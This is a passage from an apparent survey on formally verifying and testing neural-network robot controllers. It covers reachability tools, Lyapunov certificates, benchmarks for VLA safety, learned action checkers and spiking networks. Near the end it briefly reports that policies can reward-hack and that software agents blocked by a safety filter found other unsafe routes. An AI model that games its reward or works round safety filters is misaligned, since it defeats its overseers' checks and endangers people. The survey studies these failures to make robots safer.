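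The MetaRoom benchmark comes closer to a robot's situation. Its networks recognise objects in a room, and its properties require the label to stay the same when the camera moves or turns by a tiny amount, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. A robot travelling at one metre per second covers a hundredth of a millimetre in ten microseconds. The range of possible values for each pixel was computed from a detailed three-dimensional scan. In 2026, the leading tools proved the property for 93 of the 100 instances and found counterexamples for six. Some of these counterexamples may be images that no camera movement can produce, because P allows each pixel to vary separately within its range.

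Another approach puts a second network, a generator, in front of the camera network. In a benchmark about an aircraft that taxis by camera, the generator takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings and produces an image, which the camera network turns into a steering command. The verifier treats the two networks as one with four inputs, so the engineer can state P in terms of position and heading. Nine tools solved all 60 instances in 2026. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator, itself a trained network, is now part of the environment model, and the engineer still has to argue that its images represent what the real camera will see.

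### What a robustness proof is worth

The main argument for robustness proofs is that testing against attacks has a poor record. Researchers have repeatedly published defences against adversarial examples (images with small changes chosen to fool a network), only for others to break those defences with better attacks. Li and colleagues stress that a proof covers every attack within the stated limit, including those nobody has invented yet. A failed search for a counterexample gives no such assurance, and standard attacks tend to miss the counterexamples hidden in SoundnessBench.

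Robustness is also a reasonable minimum requirement. If a change too small for a person to notice makes a network misclassify a stop sign, the network is relying on the wrong features of the image, and this can happen even when its accuracy is high. One benchmark contains three networks that recognise German traffic signs with accuracies between 82% and 96%. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of the benchmark's 45 robustness properties, and no tool proved any of them in either year.

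The proof covers only changes within the stated limit. Albarghouthi mentions an experiment in which light vandalism to a stop sign could make a vehicle's vision system miss it. A sticker changes a few pixels a great deal, so a proof about slight changes to all pixels does not cover it, nor does it cover rain, glare or unfamiliar clothing. Such a proof can rule out one known cause of failure without giving the probability that the robot will overlook a person.

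Proofs also get harder as ε grows. Li and colleagues report that, unless the complexity classes P and NP are equal, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to prove even a fixed fraction of the true safe value of ε. Engineers can make proofs easier by training the network for robustness, but this usually makes it less accurate. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a method intended to make them provable. With changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, one network labelled 84% of the test images correctly and was provably robust on 66%. With changes of up to 8/255, only about 3% of the range, a network of the same design reached 57% and 35%. A household robot with that network's 43% error rate would be of little use, even if its robustness were fully proved.

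Even a proof that covered every realistic image would apply to only one output at a time. Each command moves the robot and changes what its camera sees next, so to prove that the robot never hits anything, an engineer has to analyse the network together with the robot's motion.

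## Neural networks in the control loop: proving what the robot will do over time

Suppose a network controls a car's brakes, and a verifier proves that it commands full braking whenever an obstacle is less than 20 metres away. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop, so it can still crash even though the proof is correct. A series of commands can also cause an accident when each command is harmless on its own. A robot heading for a pillar can safely pass it on either side, but if its network keeps switching between left and right, it drives into the pillar.

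An analysis that can rule out such failures starts from the closed loop, which combines the network with the robot's motion:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), N(x(t)))

Here x(t) is the robot's state at step t, such as its position and speed. The network N turns the state into a command, and f, a model of the robot's motion, gives the next state. The usual properties require the robot to reach a goal region within a given number of steps, to avoid an unsafe region throughout, or both. Engineers can also write deadlines in signal temporal logic, which Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe as an extension of temporal logic to measured quantities and time intervals. The stopping rule with a limit of half a second becomes:

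always (distance < 1 → eventually within 0.5 s (speed = 0))

### Two steps by hand

Take a robot that drives towards a wall x metres away. Each step lasts one second, and the network sets the speed to half of whatever distance remains beyond one metre:

N(x) = 0.5 × ReLU(x − 1)

x(t+1) = x(t) − N(x(t))

The robot starts between 2 and 3 metres from the wall and must never touch it. As long as its distance x is at least 1 metre, its next distance is exactly 0.5x + 0.5. The robot is therefore between 1.5 and 2 metres away after one step and between 1.25 and 1.5 metres away after two.

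A simple reachability tool works with intervals instead. For x between 2 and 3, the speed lies between 0.5 and 1. The tool subtracts the highest speed from the shortest distance and the lowest speed from the longest, which gives bounds on x(1) of 2 − 1 = 1 and 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. It then repeats the calculation from this wider interval. The speed now lies between 0 and 0.75, which gives bounds on x(2) of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and 2.5 − 0 = 2.5.

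| Step | True distance (m) | Computed distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 to 1.5 | 0.25 to 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.125 to 1.25 | −0.5 to 2.5 |

The true range halves at every step while the computed range grows, and at the third step the tool reports a possible collision, although none can happen. The error arises because the tool combines the position of a robot 2 metres away with the speed command for a robot 3 metres away. Each step adds a new error and enlarges the earlier ones.

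### Passing sets from step to step

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls tools that compute one set per step propagative. These tools have two main ways of limiting this growth. One is to split the starting set. If the tool treats the ranges from 2 to 2.5 and from 2.5 to 3 separately, the two results for the first step together run from 1.25 to 2.25, which is a third narrower than before. However, the tool must then run a separate calculation for every piece, and the number of pieces multiplies with each additional state variable.

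The other way is to use shapes that fit better than boxes. When a robot turns, the set of its possible positions turns too. A square rotated by 45 degrees fits only into an upright box of twice its area, and after a second such turn the box has four times the true area. This growth is called the wrapping effect. The tool CORA reduces it by using zonotopes, which are shapes with slanted sides, but it needs more computation as the network gets larger and the number of state variables grows.

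Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured how much over-approximation accumulates. They compared the set-based tool NNV with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a network steering a simulated rover past one round obstacle. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability covers the state space with a grid and works backwards from the collision states, much as the synthesis algorithm works backwards from a lost game. The set of starting states that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

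The grid method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, while NNV took 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. But the rover has only three state variables, so 100 grid points per variable gives a million points. A robot arm with eight variables would need 10¹⁶ points at the same resolution.

### Solving all the steps at once

Combinatorial solvers avoid the false collision in the example by putting the equations for every step, x(1), x(2) and x(3), in one problem and searching for a single run that satisfies all of them and hits the wall. Because x(1) is the same variable wherever it appears, the solver cannot pair one robot's position with another robot's speed.

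The solver needs a yes-or-no variable to record whether each network unit is active at each step. A network with 300 units requires 6,000 of these variables over 20 steps. Curved motion requires more, because the solver approximates it with flat pieces and must choose between them. The two combinatorial solvers that Akinwande and colleagues tested also accept only ReLU networks.

Their own tool, CLIPPER, keeps the connections between steps with less computation. It treats the whole run as one large network, alternating layers that describe the robot's motion with copies of the controller. Linear bound propagation can then relate the state at a late step directly to the starting state. Where the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER uses branch and bound, which can split the starting set, a network unit or the robot's state at an intermediate step. In two tests, splitting at intermediate steps as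 well as at the start made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start, with the same number of pieces.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for networks in control loops. Sampled runs indicated that four of the specifications were false, so no tool could prove them. The results for the other eight, with CORA as the strongest competitor, were:

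| Problem | State variables | Hidden units | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 300 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 500 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 192 | 30 | 3.5 s | no proof |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
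| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 106 s | 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | no proof | no proof |

Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems and CORA solved eight, but these totals include reachable sets for the false specifications. CLIPPER proved six specifications and CORA proved five. CLIPPER's advantage over the combinatorial solvers is much clearer, since they proved only three specifications and took 66 minutes and four and a half hours on the unicycle, compared with 79 seconds for CLIPPER.

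CLIPPER never split a network unit in these problems. Only seven of the 500 units in the unicycle's controller could switch during the first pass. The equations of motion caused most of the looseness, so the networks were not the main obstacle.

The proofs cover less than the names of the problems suggest. The unicycle's starting positions fill a square 0.05 units wide, and its run lasts ten seconds. The competition's problems describe continuous motion, which Akinwande and colleagues replaced with time steps of up to one second, or 0.2 seconds for the unicycle. A proof about these steps doesn't cover the motion between them or the error this replacement introduces.

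### Certificates that hold for all time

Both kinds of tool stop after a fixed number of steps. A certificate is a function of the state that makes it unnecessary to follow the robot through time. A barrier function B, for instance, must meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- whenever B(x) ≤ 0, the value of B at the next state is also at most 0.

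The robot then starts on the safe side of the barrier, and no single step can take it across. For the robot and the wall, B(x) = 1 − x works. It is negative at every starting distance between 2 and 3 metres and positive at the wall. If x is at least 1, the next distance, 0.5x + 0.5, is also at least 1, so the robot never comes closer than a metre to the wall, however long it runs.

A Lyapunov function proves that the robot settles at a target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls as the robot moves. In the example, V(x) = x − 1 halves at every step, so after ten steps the robot is within two millimetres of the one-metre mark. The states where V is below some value also form a region the robot cannot leave, as long as V falls everywhere on the region's edge.

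Such a function is hard to find. No automatic method works for all nonlinear systems, and a failed search doesn't show that the robot is unsafe. Lin and colleagues add that if the error in the robot's estimate of its own state is too large, there may be no barrier function that tolerates it.

Researchers now often train a second network to serve as the certificate. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) trains the controller and the Lyapunov function together. Training enforces the conditions only at sampled states, so a verifier must still check the states in between. Lipschitz networks make this easier because their output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. If a quantity equals 0.5 at the centre of a box and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, it stays positive everywhere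 within 0.25 of the centre. The verifier splits any box for which this argument fails. It also uses limits on how sharply the networks curve, which give tighter bounds, so it needs fewer boxes.

Splitting every side of a box in half produces four boxes for two state variables and 256 for eight. The time needed to check that V always falls, on one graphics processor, grew accordingly:

| Simulated system | State variables | Time |
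|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 13 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 8.4 min |
| SCARA arm | 8 | 9.5 h |

The SCARA arm in this test, a common type of factory robot, has three rotating joints and one sliding joint. Its state consists of the joints' four positions and four speeds. The certificate has only 128 hidden units, and the controller has 32. With a stricter limit on how fast the certificate may change, the check took 5.1 hours. The check did not finish within 12 hours on an ordinary processor, and neither did dReal, a solver that many earlier projects used. α,β-CROWN stopped with an internal error.

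The completed check proves that the simulated arm stays within a certain region and ends up close to its target, despite a disturbing vertical force at its tip of up to 0.025 newtons, about the weight of a 2.5-gram object. The arm's masses and lengths are assumed to be known. Wei and colleagues stress that the method cannot certify a robot with unknown dynamics, although an engineer can treat a modelling error as a disturbance if its maximum size is known. The certified region may also be small. For the pole on a cart, it covered about 5% of the states considered, compared with 0.2% for a standard linear controller.

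### The missing equation for the camera

In all of these examples the network receives the state itself. If it receives a camera image, the loop has another part:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), C(P(x(t))))

The camera P turns the state into an image, and the network C turns the image into a command. To analyse this loop, a verifier needs to know every image the camera could produce from a given set of states, but no equation describes P. Researchers therefore replace P with a trained image generator, as in the taxiing-aircraft benchmark.

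Akinwande and colleagues used such a generator for a car that must brake before it reaches a stopped obstacle. The generator produces an image from the distance and four random numbers, which represent everything else that can vary. Cai, Fan and Bak, who built the benchmark, had divided the car's distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. After 374 hours of computing on graphics processors, they had neither a proof nor a simulated crash for 3,868 cells. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these and left 2,752 open. Some of the progress required no analysis of the network, because a car that is slow and far enough away stops in time even if the controller never brakes.

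Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) object to the random numbers because the numbers have no physical meaning. Nobody knows what range to allow, and a wide range makes the verifier consider many images that the camera would never produce. Their world model, described in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, generates exactly one image for each state. During training, Geng and colleagues cover patches of real images to find which pixels affect the controller's command, and give those pixels more weight. They also penalise any difference between the commands the controller gives for the real and generated images.

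In four simulated tasks, this narrowed the computed range of the safety margin by a factor of 1.9 to 69 compared with a generator that uses random numbers. For the pole on a cart, a new way of splitting the starting states also reduced the undecided share from 22% to 8%.

These proofs, too, cover only generated images. They carry over to a real car only if its controller reacts to real images as it does to generated ones. Training makes the average difference between the controller's commands for real and generated images small, but the difference can still be large in a few states, possibly including the one just before a crash. A model with one image per state also leaves out any variation that the state does not describe, such as dusk or an obstacle of another colour. Removing the random numbers makes the proof tighter partly because the proof then covers fewer situations.

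Lin and colleagues verify an aircraft that follows the centre line of a runway, without modelling the camera images from which a network estimates its sideways position and heading. They assume only that the estimation errors stay within certain limits, and allow the worst possible errors within those limits at every moment. They chose the limits by measuring the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator. The aircraft provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the limits cover 99.68% of the measured errors. At 99.7%, the proof fails for the original steering rule but works with other settings of the rule.

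This makes the assumption easy to check, since an engineer can compare new measurements with the limits. But about one test error in 300 exceeded them. With a camera that takes ten pictures a second, that would happen about every half minute if large errors were equally common in service. The proof no longer applies once one occurs, though a single large error need not push the aircraft off the runway. Large errors could also be more common on a wet runway or in low sun than they were in the simulator.

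### Proving it again after retraining

Many robot controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which the robot, usually in simulation, tries actions and adjusts its network, called a policy, to earn more reward. This training doesn't change the mathematics of the closed loop, but the reward is usually not the safety property. If a crash loses 100 points and every second saved earns one, a policy that saves a second on each trip but crashes once in a thousand trips gains one point per trip and loses an average of 0.1, so training favours it. Manganaris and colleagues also warn of reward hacking, where a policy earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend.

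Training may change the network many thousands of times, but only the version that runs on the robot needs a proof. When an engineer later retrains it, the old proof no longer applies. The property and the model of the robot's motion can stay the same, but the reachable sets have to be computed again, and the engineer can't predict from the network's size how long this will take. The two navigation controllers in the CLIPPER tests have the same task and number of units and differ only in their training, but one took CLIPPER eight times as long to verify as the other, and took CORA 36 times as long.

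Part of a Lyapunov proof can remain valid when the controller changes. For the SCARA arm, the check that V is positive took nine seconds, and its result still holds because it did not involve the controller. The check that V always falls does involve the controller and took nine and a half hours. If this check fails for the new controller, the engineer has to look for another certificate, since the old one may not fit. If every change had to wait for such a check, a robot that kept learning in service could change its network at most twice a day.

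If the robot uses a camera, the evidence about images may also need renewing. The world model of Geng and colleagues can be used for any property or starting region, but they trained it to reproduce what one controller responds to. A retrained controller may rely on other pixels, which the model reproduces less well. In the runway example, the measured errors remain valid after a change to the steering rule, and redoing the calculation takes at most two seconds. If the engineer retrains the network that estimates the position, someone has to measure its errors again.

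### From benchmarks to working robots

Manganaris and colleagues describe learned policies coming into use in homes, traffic and medical work, where the surroundings are unstructured and the goals open-ended. They warn that the same growth in complexity that made these policies useful also seems to limit confidence in them. The closed-loop proofs above cover much simpler systems. The controllers in the CLIPPER competition problems have at most 512 hidden units, and the successful proofs cover between 3 and 20 seconds of simulated motion. The largest system with a Lyapunov certificate has eight state variables, none of which describes a person. For a household robot, the state would have to include everyone in the room, and f would have to predict how they move.

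For larger policies, engineers can fall back on falsification, which means searching simulations for a run that violates the specification. Lin and colleagues tried the simplest version on a rover with a conventional controller and three state variables. The rover's position estimate got worse the longer it drove in the dark. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every point of the grid, but still missed many starting states from which the worst-case errors would lead to a collision.

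## Vision-language-action models: safety evidence when proof is out of reach

The closed-loop proofs in the previous section cover controllers with at most 500 hidden units. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA) for robot arms, has seven billion parameters. It takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and returns arm movements. Nobody can yet prove that such a model is safe, so researchers record what the robot does and check the recordings against written rules.

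### From an image and an instruction to a movement

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides modern VLAs into three parts. A visual encoder divides each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A large language model then combines these lists with the words of the instruction and, in some designs, with readings of the joints' positions and speeds. An action head turns the result into a command, which typically has seven numbers: three for the hand's movement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

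Action heads come in three main kinds. A token head divides the range of each number in a command into bins and treats each bin as a word. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way in one step, 100 bins would each be a millimetre wide. The model produces these numbers one at a time, as a language model produces words, which may be too slow for fast movements.

A regression head produces all seven numbers in a single pass. This is faster, but the simplest version, trained to minimise squared error, does badly when two different actions are equally good. If half the training examples pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, it learns the average and steers into the pillar.

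A flow-matching head starts from random numbers and turns them into an action in K small steps:

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + v(aₖ, k, c) / K

Here a₀ is random, c is the output of the language model, and v is a trained network that gives the direction of each step. Some values of a₀ lead to a path left of the pillar and others to a path right of it, so the head doesn't have to average the two.

Many VLAs predict a chunk of several actions at once. If a chunk holds eight actions that each last 0.05 seconds, the robot moves for 0.4 seconds before it uses a new image.

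Training usually starts with images and text from the internet and continues with recorded demonstrations, in which a person or a planner controls the robot. One collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Training makes the model more likely to choose the action the demonstrator took at each recorded moment. This objective has no term for contact force or spilled water, so the model learns to limit force and avoid spills only to the extent that the demonstrators did.

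### Why verifiers cannot handle the whole model

OpenVLA is hard to verify partly because it has about 50 times as many parameters as the largest network in the verification competitions. The language model in a VLA uses the same kind of functions that made the competition's tiny vision transformers hard to verify, but on a far larger scale. If the VLA has a flow-matching head, a verifier would also have to cover every random starting point and follow each one through all K steps.

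The query is also harder to write down than for a camera network, because the input region P would have to contain every sentence a person might say and every image the robot's camera might capture in a kitchen. A robustness proof for a single command would provide little evidence about whether the robot breaks a glass half a minute later. Li and colleagues list certified robustness over whole trajectories among the field's open problems.

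### Scoring a recorded run

Some of these difficulties disappear in a simulator, which knows the position of every object and calculates every force. An engineer who cannot define "pushed the glass over" in pixels can define it in terms of the glass's position. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, use this to check runs from two existing collections of simulated tasks, LIBERO (on tabletops) and RoboCasa-365 (in kitchens). Those collections count only whether the robot completed the task. SafeVLA-Bench leaves the tasks unchanged and adds rules in signal temporal logic, such as:

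always (contact force < 200 N)

always (carrying an object → its tilt < 15°)

Each rule returns a score called its robustness, which is the smallest margin at any moment of the run. For the first rule, this is 200 minus the highest force in newtons. A peak of 150 newtons gives +50, a peak of 201 gives −1 and a peak of 500 gives −300. A negative score means the robot broke the rule. To compare violations measured in newtons with those measured in degrees, Fan and colleagues also convert each violation to a severity between 0 and 1. For contact forces, severity rises from 0 at 200 newtons to 1 at 400 and stays at 1 for higher forces.

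The benchmark has eight families of rules:

| What the rule limits | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 N |
| Force between a held object and furniture | 200 N |
| Force of any recorded contact | 200 N |
| Movement of an object that isn't part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of a held object during transport | 15° |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm |
| Torque in any joint | 87 N·m |
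| Contact between parts of the arm | none allowed |

The benchmark applies a rule only to tasks where it makes sense. For example, the tilt rule doesn't apply to putting a bottle into a wine rack, because that requires tilting the bottle. If only one part of a two-part task requires tilting, the rule is off for both parts, and the benchmark can miss a spill in the other part.

### Successful but unsafe

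Fan and colleagues tested 24 policies, three of them on both collections. Fifteen of the 18 tabletop policies completed more than 90% of their tasks but broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of their episodes. VLA-Adapter had the lowest violation rate of these, 18%, and completed 97.6% of its tasks.

The kitchens were harder. Success rates ranged from 32% to 82%, and between 38% and 56% of successful runs broke a rule. Five of the nine kitchen policies ran on the same episodes. Their success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of episodes without a violation stayed between 49% and 52%. The policy with the highest success rate, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, ranked sixth of nine for safety.

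Some of these violations may be caused by the task or the rule rather than the policy. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule. Either the task requires heavy contact or all the policies make heavy contact unnecessarily, and the scores don't show which. No run broke the rules on joint torque or slipping objects, so all the violations came from the other six families of rules.

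The percentages also depend heavily on the chosen limits. Lowering the force limit from 200 newtons to 100 reduces the average share of safe kitchen episodes from 49% to 26%, while raising it to 500 increases the share to 77%. On the tabletops, force violations typically lasted a single control step, a twentieth of a second. If a force violation must last at least two steps to count, the fifteen tabletop policies are unsafe in 10% to 22% of their episodes.

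On average, the ranking of the policies was largely stable under moderate changes to the limits, as Fan and colleagues report. But when they raised the force limit to 500 newtons, the safest policy lost or shared first place in all five groups of tasks. The evidence for a gap between success and safety is therefore stronger than the evidence for which policy is safest.

They also state that a good score doesn't certify physical safety. The 200-newton limit, roughly the weight of 20 kilograms, is a stand-in based on a technical specification for robots that work near people, and the simulated scenes contain no people. The simulator calculates contact once per time step, so it can miscalculate the peak force of a brief impact. No rule covers heat, actual spills or the distance to a person. A small trial on a real arm found the same kind of failure, with four of the 26 successful runs unsafe,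 but it covered only two of the eight families and relied on people judging videos.

### Two benchmarks that count differently

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 75 new tasks built around hazards such as clutter, moving obstacles and a human hand holding an object. Any violation ends the episode and counts as a failure, so "success" means something different than in SafeVLA-Bench. If a policy completed 95 of 100 tasks but broke a rule in 20 of those 95 runs, its success rate would be 95% under SafeVLA-Bench and 75% under LIBERO-Safety.

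Cui and colleagues trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 89% of episodes in one group of tasks with simulated people, but in only 35% when it had to grasp objects in unfamiliar orientations. In many failures, the robot did not collide with anything but hesitated until time ran out or picked up the wrong object. In the hardest group with hand-held obstacles, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of episodes and collided in 10%. A conventional motion planner with privileged information about the scene succeeded in 87% and never collided.

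A separate group of tasks tests whether a model refuses dangerous instructions. Cui and colleagues gave these tasks to two models that reason about scenes but don't control the robot. One refused 80% of openly malicious requests but only 20% of those with a hidden danger. The other refused 56% and 36%, respectively.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the run continue after a violation, as Fan and colleagues do, but its 200 household tasks are designed to test safety. Its rules can also require an order of events, such as closing a jar before lifting it. A monitor compiled from a rule's formula follows the run and reports the step at which the robot breaks the rule.

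A robot that never touches the jar satisfies this rule. Three VLAs without training on these tasks broke no rule in 78% to 83% of their runs, but they completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. In at least half of their clean runs, they never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate into two factors:

violation rate = share of runs with contact × violation rate in those runs

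For π0.5, this was 41% × 54%, or 22%, before training on safe demonstrations of the tasks, and 84% × 21%, or 18%, afterwards. The total hardly changed, although the robot was much safer whenever it acted. For another model, SmolVLA, the total rose from 17% to 37%, because it acted far more often and its safety when acting improved less. Even after training, 6% to 21% of successful runs broke a rule, depending on the policy.

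Peng and colleagues also compared simulation with a real robot arm, using three policies in four matched settings with 30 runs each. Success rates in simulation and on the real arm had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 means that they rise and fall together and 0 means no linear relation. For violation rates, the correlation was 0.09. This low figure may exaggerate the mismatch, since a single run changes a rate by more than three percentage points, the real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a human operator judged the real runs. Still, the result does not support using simulated violation rates to predict real ones.

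### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a future policy passes such a benchmark without a single violation. If it fails with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of the left side is about −np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore

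p ≈ 3/n

SafeVLA-Bench runs 200 episodes for each policy in each group of tabletop tasks. Even if none of the 200 failed, the failure rate could still be 1.5%. At that rate, a household robot that performs 20 tasks a day would fail about twice a week. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, an engineer needs about 300,000 episodes without a failure. At one minute each, one robot running day and night would take almost seven months. If one episode fails, the required number rises to about 474,000.

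The formula also assumes that the episodes are independent and come from the conditions in which the robot will work. Benchmarks repeat a small number of tasks, so they rarely satisfy either assumption. In one of ManiGuard's six task families, picking an object out of clutter, no policy broke a rule. Each policy ran 55 tasks three times, and 165 independent runs would give a bound of 1.8%. But the three runs of a task start from the same state. If they always turned out alike, there would be only 55 independent results, and the bound would be about 5%. Even that bound would apply only to tables like those in the benchmark.

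A simulator can produce 300,000 episodes much faster than a robot can, but the bound then holds only for the simulator. Retraining the policy also resets the count to zero.

### Networks that check a network's actions

Another approach is to check each action just before the robot executes it. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to do this. The network receives the image, the instruction, the joint readings and a proposed chunk of five actions, and estimates whether the chunk is valid. If not, the VLA proposes another chunk, up to a limit of five. On four groups of LIBERO tasks, this raised the average success rate of a weak VLA from 31% to 38%. Choosing at random among several proposals brought no consistent gain, so the improvement came from the checker's estimates rather than the extra attempts.

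The checker has several weaknesses as a safety device. On a test set of about 100,000 chunks, it passed 2% of the invalid ones. It doesn't check anything in the first 20 steps of a run. If it rejects every proposal, the robot executes the one with the highest predicted value instead of stopping. The check also nearly doubles the average time per step, to 1.1 seconds, long enough for a person to walk about a metre and a half.

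The 2% figure depends on what "invalid" means. The labels came from a third network, trained to predict reward, which estimated how much each chunk helped or harmed the task, with an extra penalty for chunks shortly before a failure. An action that completes the task but frightens a bystander could therefore count as valid. If the third network's estimates are wrong for some kind of danger, the checker learns the same error, and a test set with labels from the same source will not reveal it.

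*VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model and depth measurements to rank several proposed actions. This raised OpenVLA's success rate on another benchmark by 18 percentage points. The ranking model was trained on pairs of actions in which one led to better progress on the task. The robot always executes the highest-scoring action, even if all the proposed actions are dangerous.

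Neither checker proves anything about an action, though both papers use the word "verification". Each checker is a trained network, so an engineer needs separate evidence of how often it misses a real hazard, and the 3/n rule applies to this evidence too. The engineer can't multiply the failure rates of the policy and the checker to get a combined rate, because the two may fail together. If glare hides a glass from the camera, both networks receive the same misleading image. Shields backed by a proof, which a later section covers, avoid this problem only if they don't depend on the same camera.

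Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't complete the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of software agents in which a filter stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study of software, but a robot that keeps proposing actions until one passes the filter could behave the same way.

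### The case for these policies

The motion planner in the LIBERO-Safety tests was much safer than any VLA, but it had information that a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen lacks. Cui and colleagues used the same planner to produce their demonstrations, and a person first had to mark the key positions of the robot's hand for each task. Golog programs, behaviour trees and BDI agents likewise need someone to write down the actions and conditions in advance. The reason to use a VLA despite its weaker safety record is that it can attempt a new task from a one-sentence instruction. Li and colleagues also say these models can adapt to unfamiliar objects and have some basic common sense about physical interactions.

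The safety tests provide some evidence of this flexibility. Cui and colleagues trained π0.5 on demonstrations of steering around obstacles. When they removed the obstacles, the model took a direct path to its target instead of copying the detours. Its success rate also stayed between 56% and 61% when they changed the camera angle, the background or the objects. But without further training, the VLAs completed almost none of the ManiGuard tasks, and rewording the instruction almost eliminated SmolVLA's safe successes.

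The rules used to detect violations can also help train the policies, without anyone writing a new program for the robot. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful runs by π0.5. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe run from the same starting position, and they trained the policy to prefer the safe one. On 200 new episodes, the share that broke a rule fell from 15% to 9% on average, while the success rate fell by less than one percentage point.

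## Spiking neural networks: verifying computation in spike timing

A spiking network can be hard to verify even if it has only a few neurons, because its output depends on when its inputs arrive. Such networks interest robot builders mainly because they can run on very little power.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

A spiking neuron stores a number called its potential, which rises when spikes arrive and leaks away in between. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and the potential resets to zero. Most verification work uses the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose potential p at step t is

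p(t) = λp(t − 1) + w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + …

Here xᵢ(t) is 1 if a spike arrives on input i at step t and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that input. The leak factor λ is the fraction of the potential that remains after one step. If p(t) is at least the threshold θ, the neuron fires and the next step starts from a potential of zero. An input with a negative weight makes firing less likely. Many models also include a refractory period, a short time after each spike in which the neuron cannot fire again.

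Take a neuron with one input, a leak factor of 0.5, a weight of 0.7 and a threshold of 1. It receives two spikes in either case below:

| Step | Potential with spikes at steps 1 and 2 | Potential with spikes at steps 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05 (fires) | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.175 + 0.7 = 0.875 (does not fire) |

A rate code represents information by the number of spikes in a time window, so two inputs with the same count mean the same thing even if their spikes are spaced differently. Those inputs have different meanings in a timing code, which represents information by the gaps between spikes. The neuron responds to the timing whichever code its designer intended.

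A rate code needs many spikes to express a single value, which takes time and energy. *Hardware Implementation of Spiking Neural Networks Using Time-To-First-Spike Encoding* (2020) describes a circuit that instead represents the value by the firing time of one spike. *Sparsity-Aware Hardware-Software Co-Design of Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) also covers delta encoding, where spikes mark changes in the input. With delta encoding, a robot standing still in front of a wall receives hardly any spikes.

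### Why robot builders want them

Neuromorphic chips contain circuits that work like neurons and synapses, and they save energy by computing mainly when spikes arrive. In *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications*, Kaczmarek (2026) tested a lunar rover controller on one such chip, the BrainChip Akida. The network had about 1.2 million synapses and used a median of 1.2 milliseconds and 45 microjoules per decision. At one decision every two milliseconds, that is about 0.02 watts, while such a robot's whole computer often has to run on less than 10 watts.

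These measurements come from a real chip in a test set-up, not from a rover in operation. They don't show how much energy the chip saves, which would require running the same task on a conventional chip. A median also doesn't limit how long the slowest decision can take, which matters for meeting a deadline. Kaczmarek did not verify the network itself. The safety guarantee comes from a separate supervisor that compares each proposed action with fixed limits.

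### How timing multiplies the cases

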